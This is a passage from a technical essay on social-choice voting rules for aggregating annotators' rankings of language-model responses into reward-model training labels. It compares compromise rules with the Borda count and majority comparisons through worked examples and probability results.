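The last option is to vote on policies. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means how likely it is to give each response to each prompt. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) assume a known environment, with a fixed set of states and actions and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each person has their own reward function, which determines the expected return of every policy for that person and so ranks all the policies. If the reward functions are accurate, no labels are missing.

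Alamdari and colleagues chose voting, which uses rankings, because people's rewards have no common scale. Doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total reward, but it doesn't change how that person ranks the policies.

Since there are infinitely many policies, a policy has no ordinary rank. Alamdari and colleagues instead use the share of all policies that a person likes no better than the one being evaluated. In their experiments, which simulate monitoring five warehouses, they estimate these shares from 500,000 random policies. They adapt several voting rules, two of which closely resemble the compromise rules. Under α-approval, which corresponds to an elementary scoring rule, a person approves a policy if its share is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The max-quantile rule finds the highest share that a single policy can reach for everyone,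 which is the same idea as Fallback Bargaining.

Unanimity offers more protection when a rule chooses among policies than when it chooses from a short list of responses. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are, some policy always does at least as well for each person as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies.

The proof uses the average of all the policies. The policies form a solid shape with no dents, and the average policy is its centre of mass. Each person's reward function defines a flat cut through that point, with the policies they like better than the average on one side and those they like less on the other. A theorem by Grünbaum says that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The guarantee depends on policies that choose between actions at random and so can give each person part of what they want. A list of fixed responses contains no such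 policies.

The method is hard to use for language models because nobody has a complete model of open-ended conversation. Alamdari and colleagues also show that finding the α-approval winner is NP-hard when α is above 7/8, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. It would be more realistic to train a handful of candidate models and have annotators rank them after using each one.

### Getting a score for every response

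The Llamazares and Peña score for the Majoritarian Compromise orders responses by the rank at which they reach the quota, and breaks ties by their support at that rank. The same method works for any quota. A reward model can learn the order from pairs of responses and apply it to responses that nobody has ranked.

With a majority quota, the order in the mortgage example is direct, hedged, referral. With a quota of four, the direct response and the referral tie behind the hedged one because neither reaches the quota before the last rank. They tie even though three of the five annotators rank the direct response first and none rank the referral first. High quotas can leave much of the order undecided. A developer could leave the tied pairs out of training or break the ties by comparing support one rank higher.

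Training on pairs also avoids comparing ranks between prompts, where the same rank means different things. For example, second place out of three is a weaker result than second place out of nine. But each pair has a single label that doesn't record how close the vote was, so the gaps between the fitted scores don't show how strongly the panel favoured one response.

Grades allow a more direct method, in which the reward model predicts the median grade. Suppose five annotators give a response 5, 4, 4, 0 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The median is 4 and the mean is 2.6. If training minimises the absolute difference between the prediction and each grade, the best prediction is the median, with a total error of 9 compared with 10.4 for the mean. If it minimises the squared difference, the best prediction is the mean, with a total of 23.2 compared with 33 for the median.

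Raising a prediction slightly increases the absolute error for every grade below it and reduces it by the same amount for every grade above it, so the total is lowest when equally many grades lie on either side. Squared error gives more weight to distant grades, so the two zeros pull the prediction down. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. Here, changing one term in the training code changes how much the two dissatisfied annotators count.

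The same method works for other quotas. To find the highest grade that at least 80% of annotators meet or exceed, the developer can penalise predictions that are too high four times as heavily as predictions that are too low. In the example above, this would lower the prediction to 0.

Absolute-error training doesn't require annotators to grade the same responses, because the model can pool grades from similar responses. That makes the data much cheaper to collect, but the model may then fit differences between annotators as if they were differences between responses. Absolute-error training also doesn't reproduce Majority Judgement's tie-break, so responses with the same median grade should get about the same score.

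### How the sampled responses affect the result

Under compromise rules, as under the Borda count, a different sample of responses can change the winner. Suppose five annotators have the following rankings.

| Annotator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, E, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, A, B, C, E |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | B, C, D, E, A |
| 5 | B, D, C, E, A |

Three of the five prefer A to B. The next table shows what the Majoritarian Compromise, with a quota of three, selects from different samples when these rankings stay fixed.

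| Responses sampled | Deciding rank | Support at that rank | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | A 3, B 2 | A |
| A, B, C | 2 | A 3, B 4, C 3 | B |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | A 3, B 3, C 2, D 2 | A and B tie |
| A, B, D, E | 2 | A 3, B 3, D 3, E 1 | A, B and D tie |
| All five | 2 | A 2, B 3, C 2, D 2, E 1 | B |

Adding C changes the winner from A to B, even though no annotator changes their preference between A and B. Annotator 1 ranks C first, which leaves A with two first places and no majority. Annotators 4 and 5 place C between B and A, which pushes A out of their top two. Adding D or E instead of C has the same effect.

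The Borda winner also changes from A to B when all five responses are present, and the Copeland winner changes from A to a tie between B and C. The Copeland rule is safer when there is a Condorcet winner, because that response wins in any sample that includes it. The Majoritarian Compromise does not guarantee this. In the 100-annotator profile, it selects d from the six responses, but it would have selected c, by 58 to 42, if the developer had sampled only c and d.

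Near-copies of one answer can also change the result. In the mortgage example, Fallback Bargaining selects the hedged response. If two paraphrases of the direct response are added and every annotator ranks them immediately below the original, the three annotators who prefer the direct response now rank the hedged one fourth. The other two still rank the direct response third, so it has everyone's support at rank 3 and wins.

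Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often merge exact copies of a response before training, but that slightly reworded ones are harder to deal with. Freedman chose instant-runoff voting as the main rule because near-duplicates don't change its outcome, and also prompted the language model for candidates that differ along specified moral dimensions.

A developer using a compromise rule would have to take similar care over the sample, and should at least use the same number of responses for every prompt. The developer could also borrow Alamdari and colleagues' approach to policies, and measure each response by the share of a large reference sample that an annotator's reward model ranks below it. One extra response would then make little difference, although the developer would still have to decide what belongs in the reference sample.

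## What scoring-rule analysis proves, and how often it matters

In the 100-annotator profile, the Majoritarian Compromise does not select a response that wins every head-to-head vote. Mathematicians who study scoring rules have worked out how such disagreements arise. Their results also apply to compromise rules, because a response's support at rank r is its score under an elementary scoring rule. Merlin and colleagues use this link to show how much compromise rules can differ from the Borda count and from majority comparisons.

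### How supports add up to a score

Take any scoring rule for m responses that gives w₁ points for first place, w₂ for second and so on, down to wₘ = 0 for last. Write Sᵣ for a response's support at rank r. The response's total score is then

(w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + … + (wₘ₋₁ − wₘ)Sₘ₋₁.

An annotator who ranks the response third, for example, counts towards its support at rank 3 and every later rank, so that annotator contributes (w₃ − w₄) + (w₄ − w₅) + …, which adds up to w₃. The weight on each rank is the number of points a response loses by dropping one place from there. A scoring rule is strict if a response loses points with every such drop, so that every rank counts.

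Under the Borda count, a response loses one point for each place it drops in a ranking, so all the weights are equal and the Borda score is S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ₋₁. Llamazares and Peña divide this sum by m − 1 and describe the Borda score as a response's average support.

Merlin and colleagues rescale each rule so that the points for all the places add up to one. An elementary rule then gives 1/r to each of an annotator's top r responses, and the Borda count is a mixture in which the rule for rank r has the weight

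2r / (m(m − 1)).

With three responses, the weights are 1/3 for rank 1 and 2/3 for rank 2, which gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0 points for the three places, as it should. (The published formula has m − r where r should be. For three responses that would give 5/6, 1/6 and 0, which is not the Borda count.)

A compromise rule puts all its weight on a single rank, which depends on the submitted rankings, so adding annotators can change the rule that is in effect used to count everyone's labels. In the mortgage example, the Majoritarian Compromise selects the direct response. Suppose a second batch of five annotators ranks the same responses. Two rank them hedged, direct, referral. The other three rank them referral, direct, hedged; referral, hedged, direct; and direct, referral, hedged. No response has a majority of first places in this batch, so the count moves to rank 2, where the direct response wins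 with the support of four annotators. The direct response wins in each batch, but if the developer pools them, no response has a majority of the ten first places, and the hedged response wins at rank 2 with the support of eight annotators, against seven for the direct response.

Under a scoring rule, a response that scores highest in each batch of labels also has the highest total. This property is called consistency. The economist Peyton Young proved that any rule that is consistent and continuous, and that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike, must be a scoring rule. A consistent rule can still favour compromise. In *Evaluating Compromise in Social Choice Functions*, Hatzivelkos and Maretic (2022) define a measure of divergence that is low when a response is a good compromise. They prove that minimising a simple version of it meets Young's conditions, so that rule gives fixed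 points for each place. A developer who collects labels in batches may prefer such a rule to one whose deciding rank changes with the labels.

The choice of rule doesn't matter if one response has the most support at every rank. Llamazares and Peña prove that such a response, and only such a response, wins under every scoring rule and every other rule that rewards higher support, including the compromise rules.

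### Three responses and three winners

When no response leads at every rank, the rules can disagree even on a short list. Suppose eleven annotators rank three responses: two rank them A > B > C, three A > C > B, four B > C > A, and two C > B > A.

| Response | Support at rank 1 | Support at rank 2 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **5** | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 8 | **12** |
| C | 2 | **9** | 11 |

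Plurality voting selects A, which six of the eleven annotators rank last. The Majoritarian Compromise selects C at rank 2, because no option has the six supporters it requires at rank 1. The Borda count selects B, which is also the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by six votes to five.

If a first place is worth one point and a second place x points, A scores 5, B scores 4 + 4x and C scores 2 + 7x. A wins if x is below 1/4, B wins if x is between 1/4 and 2/3, and C wins if x is above 2/3.

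The mathematician Donald Saari plotted such results as points in a triangle. Each corner represents one response receiving all the points, and the centre represents a three-way tie. The shares of the points that A, B and C receive determine the result's position, and the closest corner belongs to the winner. Plurality voting gives one position and the elementary rule for rank 2 gives another. Every other scoring rule for three responses falls on the straight line between them, which Saari called the procedure line. The Borda count is always two-thirds of the way along this line from the plurality end.

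For these eleven annotators, the line begins in the part of the triangle where A leads, crosses the part where B leads and ends where C leads. Strict scoring rules use the points between its ends. A compromise rule can use only the ends, so it selects A with a quota of up to five and C with a quota of six to nine. At higher quotas all three responses tie at the last rank, so no quota selects B alone.

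Longer lists of responses allow more disagreement between rules. With m responses there are m − 1 elementary rules, and Saari proved that a single profile can give each of them a different winner. Near a complete tie, any set of scores for one elementary rule can occur together with any set of scores for the others. The proof starts from a profile in which every ranking is equally common, so all responses tie under every rule. Small changes to this profile then affect one elementary rule at a time.

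The simplest such change is for one annotator to swap the responses in places r and r + 1. One response gains a supporter at rank r, the other loses one, and support at every other rank stays the same. With a large enough panel, swaps like this can put any response in the lead at any rank without changing support at the other ranks. Merlin and colleagues used this principle to build the 100-annotator profile.

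### When no quota selects the most broadly liked response

Merlin and colleagues ask whether the efficient compromises always include the responses that other methods favour. A response is an efficient compromise if, for some rank k, no other response is in more labellers' top k, and the number of labellers who place it there is higher than any response's count for the top k − 1.

If there is only one efficient compromise, every strict scoring rule selects it. This response has the largest support at every efficient rank. At an inefficient rank, the largest support is no higher than it was at some earlier efficient rank, where this response already had it. Its support can't fall as lower ranks are counted, so it leads at the inefficient rank too, perhaps in a tie. Because it leads at every rank, every scoring rule selects it. Under a strict scoring rule it wins alone, because no other response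 matches its support at rank 1.

When there are two or more efficient compromises, a strict scoring rule can select a response that is not one of them. We can construct an example by duplicating the eleven annotators above and adding a poor response, D, that all 22 rank last. A still leads at rank 1 and C at rank 2, while A, B and C all have unanimous support at rank 3. If one annotator who ranks B third and D fourth then swaps them, B loses its unanimous support at rank 3, while A and C keep theirs.

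| Response | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | 10 | **22** | 42 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 21 | **45** |
| C | 4 | **18** | **22** | 44 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B has the most Borda points and beats every other response head to head, but it leads at no rank. The efficient compromises are A and C, and no quota selects B. Merlin and colleagues use the same steps to prove the result for any strict scoring rule, any list of at least four responses, and any number of efficient compromises from two to m − 2. Their construction doesn't cover m − 1, but that case occurs in the 100-annotator profile, where five of the six responses are efficient compromises and the sixth is the Borda winner.

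The Borda count and majority comparisons can choose a response that is not an efficient compromise only when there are at least four responses. If every response is last for somebody, none has unanimous support until the last rank, where all of them do, so all count as efficient compromises. A response can therefore be excluded only when some other response is last for nobody. Suppose there are three responses and C is last for nobody. An annotator who prefers B to C must then rank B first, because C is never last. B can beat C only if a majority rank B first, and B then leads at rank 1 and is an efficient compromise. A similar count shows that a Borda winner cannot be excluded either.

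The Condorcet winner can do worse than B did. Llamazares and Peña give an example with eleven voters. Four rank the responses P, Q, R, S; two rank them Q, R, P, S; two Q, P, R, S; two R, P, Q, S; and one Q, R, S, P. P is the Condorcet winner, beating Q and R by six votes to five and S by ten to one. Yet Q has more support than P at every rank before the last, by 5 to 4, 9 to 8 and 11 to 10. No scoring rule or compromise rule can rank P above Q given these supports.

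Q and R are both efficient compromises here, because everyone ranks them in the top three. If one of the four annotators who rank P, Q, R, S swaps R and S, R loses its unanimous support and Q becomes the only efficient compromise. Every scoring rule and every quota short of unanimity at the last rank then selects Q, even though a majority of annotators still prefers P to Q. This happens because supports record how many annotators put a response in each place, but not which ones, so they can't show that the same six people prefer P to Q.

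The general proof relies on another of Saari's theorems. Under this theorem, the majority result for each pair and the orders under m − 2 scoring rules can be chosen independently, as long as no mixture of those rules gives the Borda count. This condition is necessary because a response's Borda score is its total votes across all pairwise comparisons. Merlin and colleagues use the theorem to make one response the Condorcet winner while others lead at each rank. They then add a response at the bottom of every ranking and have one annotator swap it with the Condorcet winner. They obtain the result for any number of efficient compromises from one to m − 2.

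Because the Borda count depends on pairwise votes, it also can't select a response that loses every head-to-head contest, since that response's average win rate is below one half. Llamazares and Peña show that the Majoritarian Compromise can select such a response when there are three or more to choose from. In their example, fifteen voters rank three responses, and one of these is first for only three voters but in the top two for eleven. It wins at rank 2, where the others have nine and ten supporters, although each of them beats it head-to-head by eight votes to seven.

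### What a strong result at one rank can hide

With preference labels, likewise, a response that does well at every rank can lose to one whose support happens to peak at the rank where the count stops. The system that ballroom dancing judges use can produce a similar result.

*Skating System Unveiled* (Horn, Nüsken and colleagues, 2025) analyses the method that the World DanceSport Federation uses to decide finals. Each judge ranks the couples, usually six at most. The count works like the Majoritarian Compromise, with one more tie-break. If the leading couples have equal support at the deciding rank, the count adds up the places each of them received within the counted ranks, and the lowest sum wins. Horn and colleagues prove that this tie-break can only choose among couples that Bucklin voting would have tied, so it can't bring back a couple that earlier steps ruled out.

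An example with made-up marks from five judges illustrates the system. Four of the six couples have a claim to win, and the table shows their support at the first four ranks.

| Couple | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Plurality |
| 32 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Borda count |
| 33 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Skating System |
| 34 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Majority comparisons |

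(The printed marks contain an error, because one judge gives two couples sixth place, but correcting it changes none of these winners.)

Couple 33 wins because three judges rank it second, although no judge ranks it first and one ranks it last. Couple 32 has more support at ranks 1, 3 and 4, and no judge ranks it below fourth, but it loses because it has one fewer supporter at rank 2. Couple 31 has the most first places and finishes last of the six. If the judges were annotators and the couples were responses, a reward model trained on this result would learn to score 33 above 32, even though the judges rank 32 higher on average.

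One remedy is to use support at all the ranks. The Borda count adds it up, and Llamazares and Peña also propose a Geometric rule that multiplies it, which heavily penalises a response for low support at any one rank. In the dance example, the Geometric rule selects couple 32, and couple 33 scores zero because it has no first places. A drawback is that a response that everybody ranks second could never win.

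The Majoritarian Compromise limits how poor its winner can be. *Social acceptability and the majoritarian compromise rule* (Diss, Gassi and Moyouwou, 2022) shows that, with an even number of responses, at least as many annotators place the winner in the upper half of their ranking as in the lower half. With an odd number m of responses, the middle position counts for neither half, and the guarantee depends on the size of the panel. It holds for every set of rankings if an even panel has at most 2m + 2 annotators or an odd panel has at most m + 2. For five responses, that means even panels of up to twelve and odd panels of up to seven.

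Panels of three to five annotators are always within these limits. Beyond them, the failures can be mild. For example, when nine annotators rank three responses, one might rank the winner first, six second and two last. More annotators then place it in the lower half than in the upper half, but most place it in the middle.

Diss and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds for panels of any size if preferences are single-peaked. This means the responses can be arranged in a line, for instance from shortest to longest, so that each annotator likes a response less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Labels that differ only because of tastes in length might fit this pattern, but those that also reflect accuracy, tone and willingness to answer probably would not.

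### How often the winners differ on large panels

One can object that the proofs of these theorems use specially built profiles in which the responses are nearly tied. In the 100-annotator profile, the leader has only four more first places than the weakest responses. In the 22-annotator profile, a single swap at the bottom of one ranking stops B from being an efficient compromise.

The objection is fair for the formal claim about efficient compromises. Without that swap, B would only share a three-way tie when the quota is above 18. The more practical result is that a majority quota selects C although B wins the Borda count and every head-to-head vote. This result doesn't depend on the swap or on a single annotator in a large panel. If the eleven annotators represented a population of 11,000, B would win each of its close contests by a thousand votes and still lose under the Majoritarian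 Compromise.

To estimate how often such profiles occur, voting theorists usually assume impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks one of the m! possible rankings of m responses, all equally likely. Under this assumption, voters share no standards, and with many voters the responses are nearly tied.

Under this assumption, the Majoritarian Compromise becomes a fixed elementary rule when the panel is large. Each of the m responses is in a random ranking's top r with probability r/m, so its share of support at rank r will be close to r/m. Responses therefore don't reach the majority quota until the middle of the list. The count almost always stops at rank m/2 if m is even and at rank (m + 1)/2 if m is odd. The known results for elementary rules therefore also apply to the Majoritarian Compromise.

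Gehrlein (1981), in *Borda efficiency of constant scoring rules with large electorates*, worked out which elementary rules are most likely to select the Borda winner. For any two responses, the gap between their supports at rank r is correlated with the gap between their Borda scores, and under impartial culture the correlation is

√(3r(m − r) / (m² − 1)).

The higher this correlation, the more often the elementary rule selects the Borda winner. The correlation is the same for ranks r and m − r and is highest at the middle ranks. With six responses, it is 0.65 at ranks 1 and 5, 0.83 at ranks 2 and 4, and 0.88 at rank 3. Gehrlein also reports that the elementary rules at the middle ranks select the Condorcet winner most often. On large random panels, a majority quota thus stops at the elementary rule that most often selects the Borda and Condorcet winners. A quota of 80% would stop at rank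 5 of six, where the elementary rule agrees with the Borda count no more often than plurality voting does.

With three responses, even the best elementary rule fails to select the Borda winner in about 24% of profiles. Plurality voting selects it in 75.8% of profiles. By Gehrlein's symmetry, the elementary rule for rank 2, which the Majoritarian Compromise uses here, selects it equally often.

Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet’s profiles*, give matching figures for the Condorcet winner. One exists in 91.2% of profiles with three responses. Plurality voting selects it in 69.1% of all profiles and a different response in 22.2%, so it misses about 24% of the Condorcet winners that exist. The symmetry again gives the same figure for the Majoritarian Compromise. (Gehrlein's paper states that plurality voting finds over 90% of Condorcet winners. That figure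 is hard to reconcile with the later calculation and seems to belong to the Borda count, which Merlin, Tataru and Valognes say misses almost 10%.)

In 53.5% of these profiles, one response leads at both ranks, so all scoring rules and the Majoritarian Compromise select it. Scoring rules can all agree and still contradict the majority, as Condorcet showed in 1785 with an 81-voter example. Pierre beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jacques by 60 to 21. But Paul has 39 first places to Pierre's 31, and each is in the top two for 70 voters, so every scoring rule that values a first place above a second selects Paul. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes calculate that all scoring rules agree on a response other than the Condorcet winner in only 1.8% of profiles. The Majoritarian Compromise fails to select the Condorcet winner far more often, so in most of those cases scoring rules disagree. A different choice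 of points may then select the Condorcet winner, as in the first eleven-annotator example, but sometimes no scoring rule does.

The Median Voting Rule does worse because it doesn't break ties by support. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2003), in *On Some Limitations of the Median Voting Rule*, found that it is less likely than the Borda count, plurality voting or the Copeland rule to produce a single winner, and less likely to select the Condorcet winner alone. The reason is that ties are common under impartial culture. With three responses and a large panel, about two-thirds of annotators rank each response in their top two, so all three pass the majority quota and tie. With four responses, close to half do, and the chance that exactly one response is above half is about 18%. Breaking ties by support fixes most of this weakness.

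Fallback Bargaining has a similar problem that a tie-break can't solve. On a large random panel, every response will be someone's last choice, so the count almost always reaches the last rank and returns the whole list.

### How often they differ on small panels

Few prompts in a preference dataset have a large panel. For small ones, the possible rankings are few enough to check case by case.

With three annotators and three responses, the Majoritarian Compromise always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists. If at least two annotators share a first choice, that response is the Condorcet winner and also wins under the Majoritarian Compromise. If all three first choices differ, the rankings may form a cycle, in which case there is no Condorcet winner and all three responses tie. Otherwise, one response is first for one annotator and second for the other two, so it beats both rivals and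 has unanimous support at rank 2.

With five annotators, a response with three first places again wins under both methods. Otherwise, the first places split 2, 2 and 1, and the second places can be filled in 32 ways. Whenever one of these cases has a Condorcet winner, that response has the most support at rank 2, though sometimes in a tie.

The next table compares these panels with a very large one, again assuming that all rankings are equally likely. A miss means that the winner under the other standard is neither first nor tied for first under the Majoritarian Compromise. For the Borda count, a miss means that the two sets of winners share no response.

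| Panel ranking three responses | Misses the Condorcet winner | Misses the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators | Never | Never |
| 5 annotators | Never | 0.8% of profiles |
| Very large | 22% of profiles | 24% of profiles |

On a panel of this size, the two rules separate completely in 60 of the 7,776 possible profiles (0.8%), and all 60 are the mortgage example with the names of the responses or annotators rearranged.

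Random rankings almost certainly understate how often this pattern occurs in practice. The pattern requires two groups with opposing first choices and an answer that both can accept, which is the situation that leads developers to consider compromise rules. A low average rate of disagreement is therefore not very reassuring if the disagreements are concentrated on the prompts that divide annotators.

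When annotators rank more responses, the Majoritarian Compromise can also miss a Condorcet winner on a very small panel. Suppose three annotators rank five responses, from best to worst, as ABCDE, CBADE and DEABC. A wins every head-to-head vote by two to one and has the most Borda points. The rule selects B, because two annotators rank B second and no other response is in more than one annotator's top two. With seven annotators, three responses are enough for the rule to miss a Condorcet winner outright.

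On panels of this size, the choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of rule. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, point out that the usual calculations compare a rule's winner with the majority preference in the same sample, and ask instead how often a rule applied to a sample agrees with the majority in the population. If 60% of a population prefers X to Y, a random panel of five will have a majority for Y about 32% of the time. No voting rule can correct for this sampling error, which is far larger than the difference between the Borda count and the Majoritarian Compromise in the table.

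### How real rankings may differ

Merlin, Tataru and Valognes describe impartial culture as a rather extreme case and consider its results low estimates of how often scoring rules find the Condorcet winner. They cite several models in which voters have more in common. In one family, each voter's ranking makes others more likely to share it, and scoring rules find the Condorcet winner more often as this effect grows. With three candidates, single-peaked preferences also clearly reduce the differences between scoring rules and majority comparisons. In a model that starts from how much each voter values each candidate, the chance that the Borda count agrees with the majority approaches one as the number of voters increases.

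The direction of the correction is less certain for preference labels. When one response contains an obvious error, annotators will mostly agree, and so will the rules. But developers often sample all the responses to a prompt from the same model, and those responses can be close in quality, which makes near-ties common. The labelling format can add to the problem. Gehrlein and Valognes's *Condorcet Efficiency* studies voters who are indifferent between some candidates. When these voters have to give complete rankings, with ties broken at random, a Condorcet winner is less likely to exist and every scoring rule is less likely to find it. An annotation form that doesn't allow ties could have the same effect when annotators see no difference between two responses.

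Results also vary with the probability model and the treatment of ties. *When ties are possible* considers three candidates and an even number of voters, and assumes that every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Because an even number of voters can produce ties, the study uses weak Condorcet winners, which lose no head-to-head contest but may tie some. In its simulations of small groups, the elementary rule for rank 2 was typically the least likely of the rules compared to select one. The Majoritarian Compromise uses this rule when no response has enough first places and plurality voting otherwise, so the simulations describe only part of its behaviour on such panels.

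All of these frequencies come from models, and the dance marks are invented too. Most published preference data can't provide observed frequencies, because pair labels don't show how much support a response has at any rank. A developer who has complete rankings from several annotators per prompt could measure directly how often the rules disagree. The rate would be most useful if it covered only prompts where the annotators are divided, since easy prompts would lower the average even though the choice of rule matters just as much for the hard ones.

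## Which minorities the rules hear and which they ignore

The quota determines how large a minority must be to change the outcome on prompts that divide the annotators. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. The Majoritarian Compromise stops at rank 1, where A has 51 supporters, so it selects A, which the other 49 rank last. Plurality voting, the Median Voting Rule and Majority Judgement with ranks as grades also select A. The Borda count selects B, by 149 points to 102. Fallback Bargaining also selects B, because all 100 annotators rank it in their top two.

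Now suppose that 99 annotators rank the responses A, B, C and one ranks them B, C, A. The Borda count switches to A, by 198 points to 101, but Fallback Bargaining still selects B, because all 100 annotators rank B in their top two and only 99 rank A there. The one dissenter may have a serious objection to A. But the result would change in the same way if that annotator agreed with the other 99, read the scale upside down and entered C, B, A.

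### How many annotators can stop a response

If n annotators vote with a quota of q, any n − q + 1 of them can stop a response from reaching the quota before the last rank by ranking it last. On a panel of 100, this takes 50 annotators if the quota is 51, 21 if it is 80, and one if it is 100. The Borda count has no quota, but with the two rankings above, it switches from A to B once more than a third of annotators prefer B.

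Keeping a response below the quota doesn't always block it, because the count may reach the last rank, where every response ties. Merlin and colleagues give an example with ten voters and four candidates, treated here as annotators and responses. Four annotators rank the responses a, b, c, d; three rank them b, c, d, a; two rank them c, d, a, b; and one ranks them d, a, b, c.

| Quota | Selected | Annotators who rank it first | Annotators who rank it last |
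|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | a | 4 | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | b | 3 | 2 |
| 8 or 9 | c | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | All four tie | | |

As the quota rises to nine, each change of winner leaves fewer annotators with their last choice. With a quota of ten, every response has at least one annotator against it, so the rule can't separate c from d, even though four annotators rank d last.

If a panel splits into m equal groups and each group ranks a different one of m responses last, no rule can block all m responses. A group therefore needs more than 1/m of the panel before any rule that treats all annotators equally and all responses equally can guarantee it a veto. With three responses and 100 annotators, a quota of 67 lets any 34 annotators, the smallest group above one third, block the response they all rank last. The count also always stops by rank 2. With a quota of 68, some panels would end in a three-way tie.

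### What a united group can force

Kondratev and Nesterov (2019), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, work out how large a group of voters must be to guarantee an outcome however everyone else votes. They measure majority power by the share of voters a group must exceed to guarantee that one of k candidates wins, when all its members rank those k above the rest, in any order. They measure veto power by the share a group must exceed to guarantee that none of l candidates wins, when all its members rank those l below the rest.

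For a fixed number of candidates, the two measures describe the same power, since blocking three of five candidates means that one of the other two wins. The table shows the results of Kondratev and Nesterov's formulas for annotators who rank five responses.

| What the group's members agree on | Majoritarian Compromise | Plurality voting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their favourite | 50% | 50% | 80% |
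| Their top two | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Their top three | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Their top four, and so their last choice | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The Majoritarian Compromise needs only half in every row because, when more than half of the annotators share the same k favourites, each favourite has a majority by rank k and the count stops there at the latest. Up to that rank, any other response can have support only from annotators outside the group, who are too few to reach the quota. The same reasoning applies to the Median Voting Rule and the Bucklin method.

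With a higher quota, a united group of q annotators always succeeds, and on a long list no smaller group is certain to. Kondratev and Nesterov include fallback bargaining with any quota among the rules that need only half, but this holds only for majority quotas. In the 51–49 example, Fallback Bargaining does not select the favourite shared by 51 annotators. Kondratev and Nesterov don't measure Majority Judgement, and they leave open whether similar measures would work for grades.

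Plurality voting does badly when a group splits its first places. Kondratev and Nesterov illustrate this with an invented election, adapted here to five responses, P, Q, R, S and T. Of 100 annotators, 22 rank P first and 21 rank Q first. The other 57 all rank R, S and T above P and Q but divide their first places among the three, and only 18 of them put R first. Plurality voting selects P, which 58 annotators rank last.

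The Majoritarian Compromise selects R because the 43 annotators outside the group all rank it second. These annotators cannot make P or Q win, but they decide which of the majority's three favourites does. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. It also needs only half in every row of the table, but it eliminates R first and eventually selects T. The measures therefore don't show how much influence a minority has over which of the majority's favourites wins.

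Under the Borda count, even 80% of the annotators can't always secure their shared favourite among five responses, while just over half can always block their shared last choice. Kondratev and Nesterov conclude that the Borda count is among the best rules for protecting minorities, but they ultimately recommend Black's rule for that purpose. It selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. In the 51–49 example, A is the Condorcet winner, so Black's rule gives the 49 annotators their last choice, just as the Majoritarian Compromise does. Black's rule scores well on protecting minorities because of profiles without a Condorcet winner, but a divided panel may well have one.

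The proportional veto core, which Kondratev and Nesterov also recommend for minorities, handles both examples better. It lets any group of annotators block a share of the responses roughly equal to the group's share of all annotators. With three responses, 49 annotators out of 100 can block one, so they block A, and B wins. A single annotator out of 100 can't block anything, so A wins in the 99–1 example. But Kondratev and Nesterov see limited practical use for this method, because it is hard to compute, often leaves more than one winner and is extremely easy to manipulate.

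### Whether enough annotators place the winner in their upper half

Another approach is to check the selected response itself. Diss and colleagues call a response socially acceptable if at least as many annotators place it in the upper half of their ranking as in the lower half. The Majoritarian Compromise always selects a socially acceptable response when the number of responses is even.

In the 51–49 example, A passes because 51 annotators place it in the upper half and 49 in the lower. B also passes, because 49 rank it first and the other 51 place it exactly in the middle. The test rules out C but gives no reason to prefer B to A.

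A response can also fail the test when nobody ranks it last. Diss and colleagues construct a profile with five alternatives and 14 voters in which the Majoritarian Compromise produces two tied winners. One of them is first for four voters, third for five and fourth for five. It fails because only four voters rank it above the middle and five rank it below. A passes despite 49 last places because the test counts only how many annotators rank a response above or below the middle, not how far above or below they rank it.

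Diss and colleagues also prove that the Majoritarian Compromise always passes the test if preferences are single-crossing, meaning that the annotators can be arranged in a line, perhaps from most cautious to most permissive, so that the preference between any two responses changes at most once along it. Any panel with only two different rankings fits this pattern, including the 51–49 panel. The rule can therefore pass the test and still give almost half of the annotators their last choice. Yilmaz and Sertel proved that it never selects a response that more than half of the annotators rank last.

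A developer could instead score the responses by the same standard as the test. The "half accepted, half rejected" rule adds one point for each annotator who ranks a response in the upper half and subtracts one for each who ranks it in the lower half. Diss and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only scoring rule whose winners always pass the test. With three responses, it gives the same order as the Borda count, so it selects B, with 49 points to A's 2. With six responses, it treats first and third place as equal, which discards much of what the annotators reported.

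### Sharing the loss equally

A more basic objection to calling these methods compromise rules is that they impose a willingness to compromise on the annotators but don't ensure that everyone gives something up. In the 51–49 example, the majority quota leaves 51 annotators with their first choice and 49 with their last. Unanimity doesn't ensure an even outcome either. In the earlier 100-annotator profile, Fallback Bargaining gave some annotators their first choice and others their fifth out of six.

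The equal-loss principle applies to the outcome instead. An annotator's loss is the number of places between their first choice and the selected response, and the best response is the one that makes these losses as equal as possible. In the 51–49 example, selecting A gives 51 annotators a loss of 0 and the other 49 a loss of 2. Selecting B gives the 51 a loss of 1 and the 49 a loss of 0. Selecting C gives the 51 a loss of 2 and the 49 a loss of 1.

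The losses are as close together for C as for B, although all 100 annotators prefer B. The principle therefore needs a further condition that rules out a response if everyone prefers the same alternative to it, which eliminates C and lets B win.

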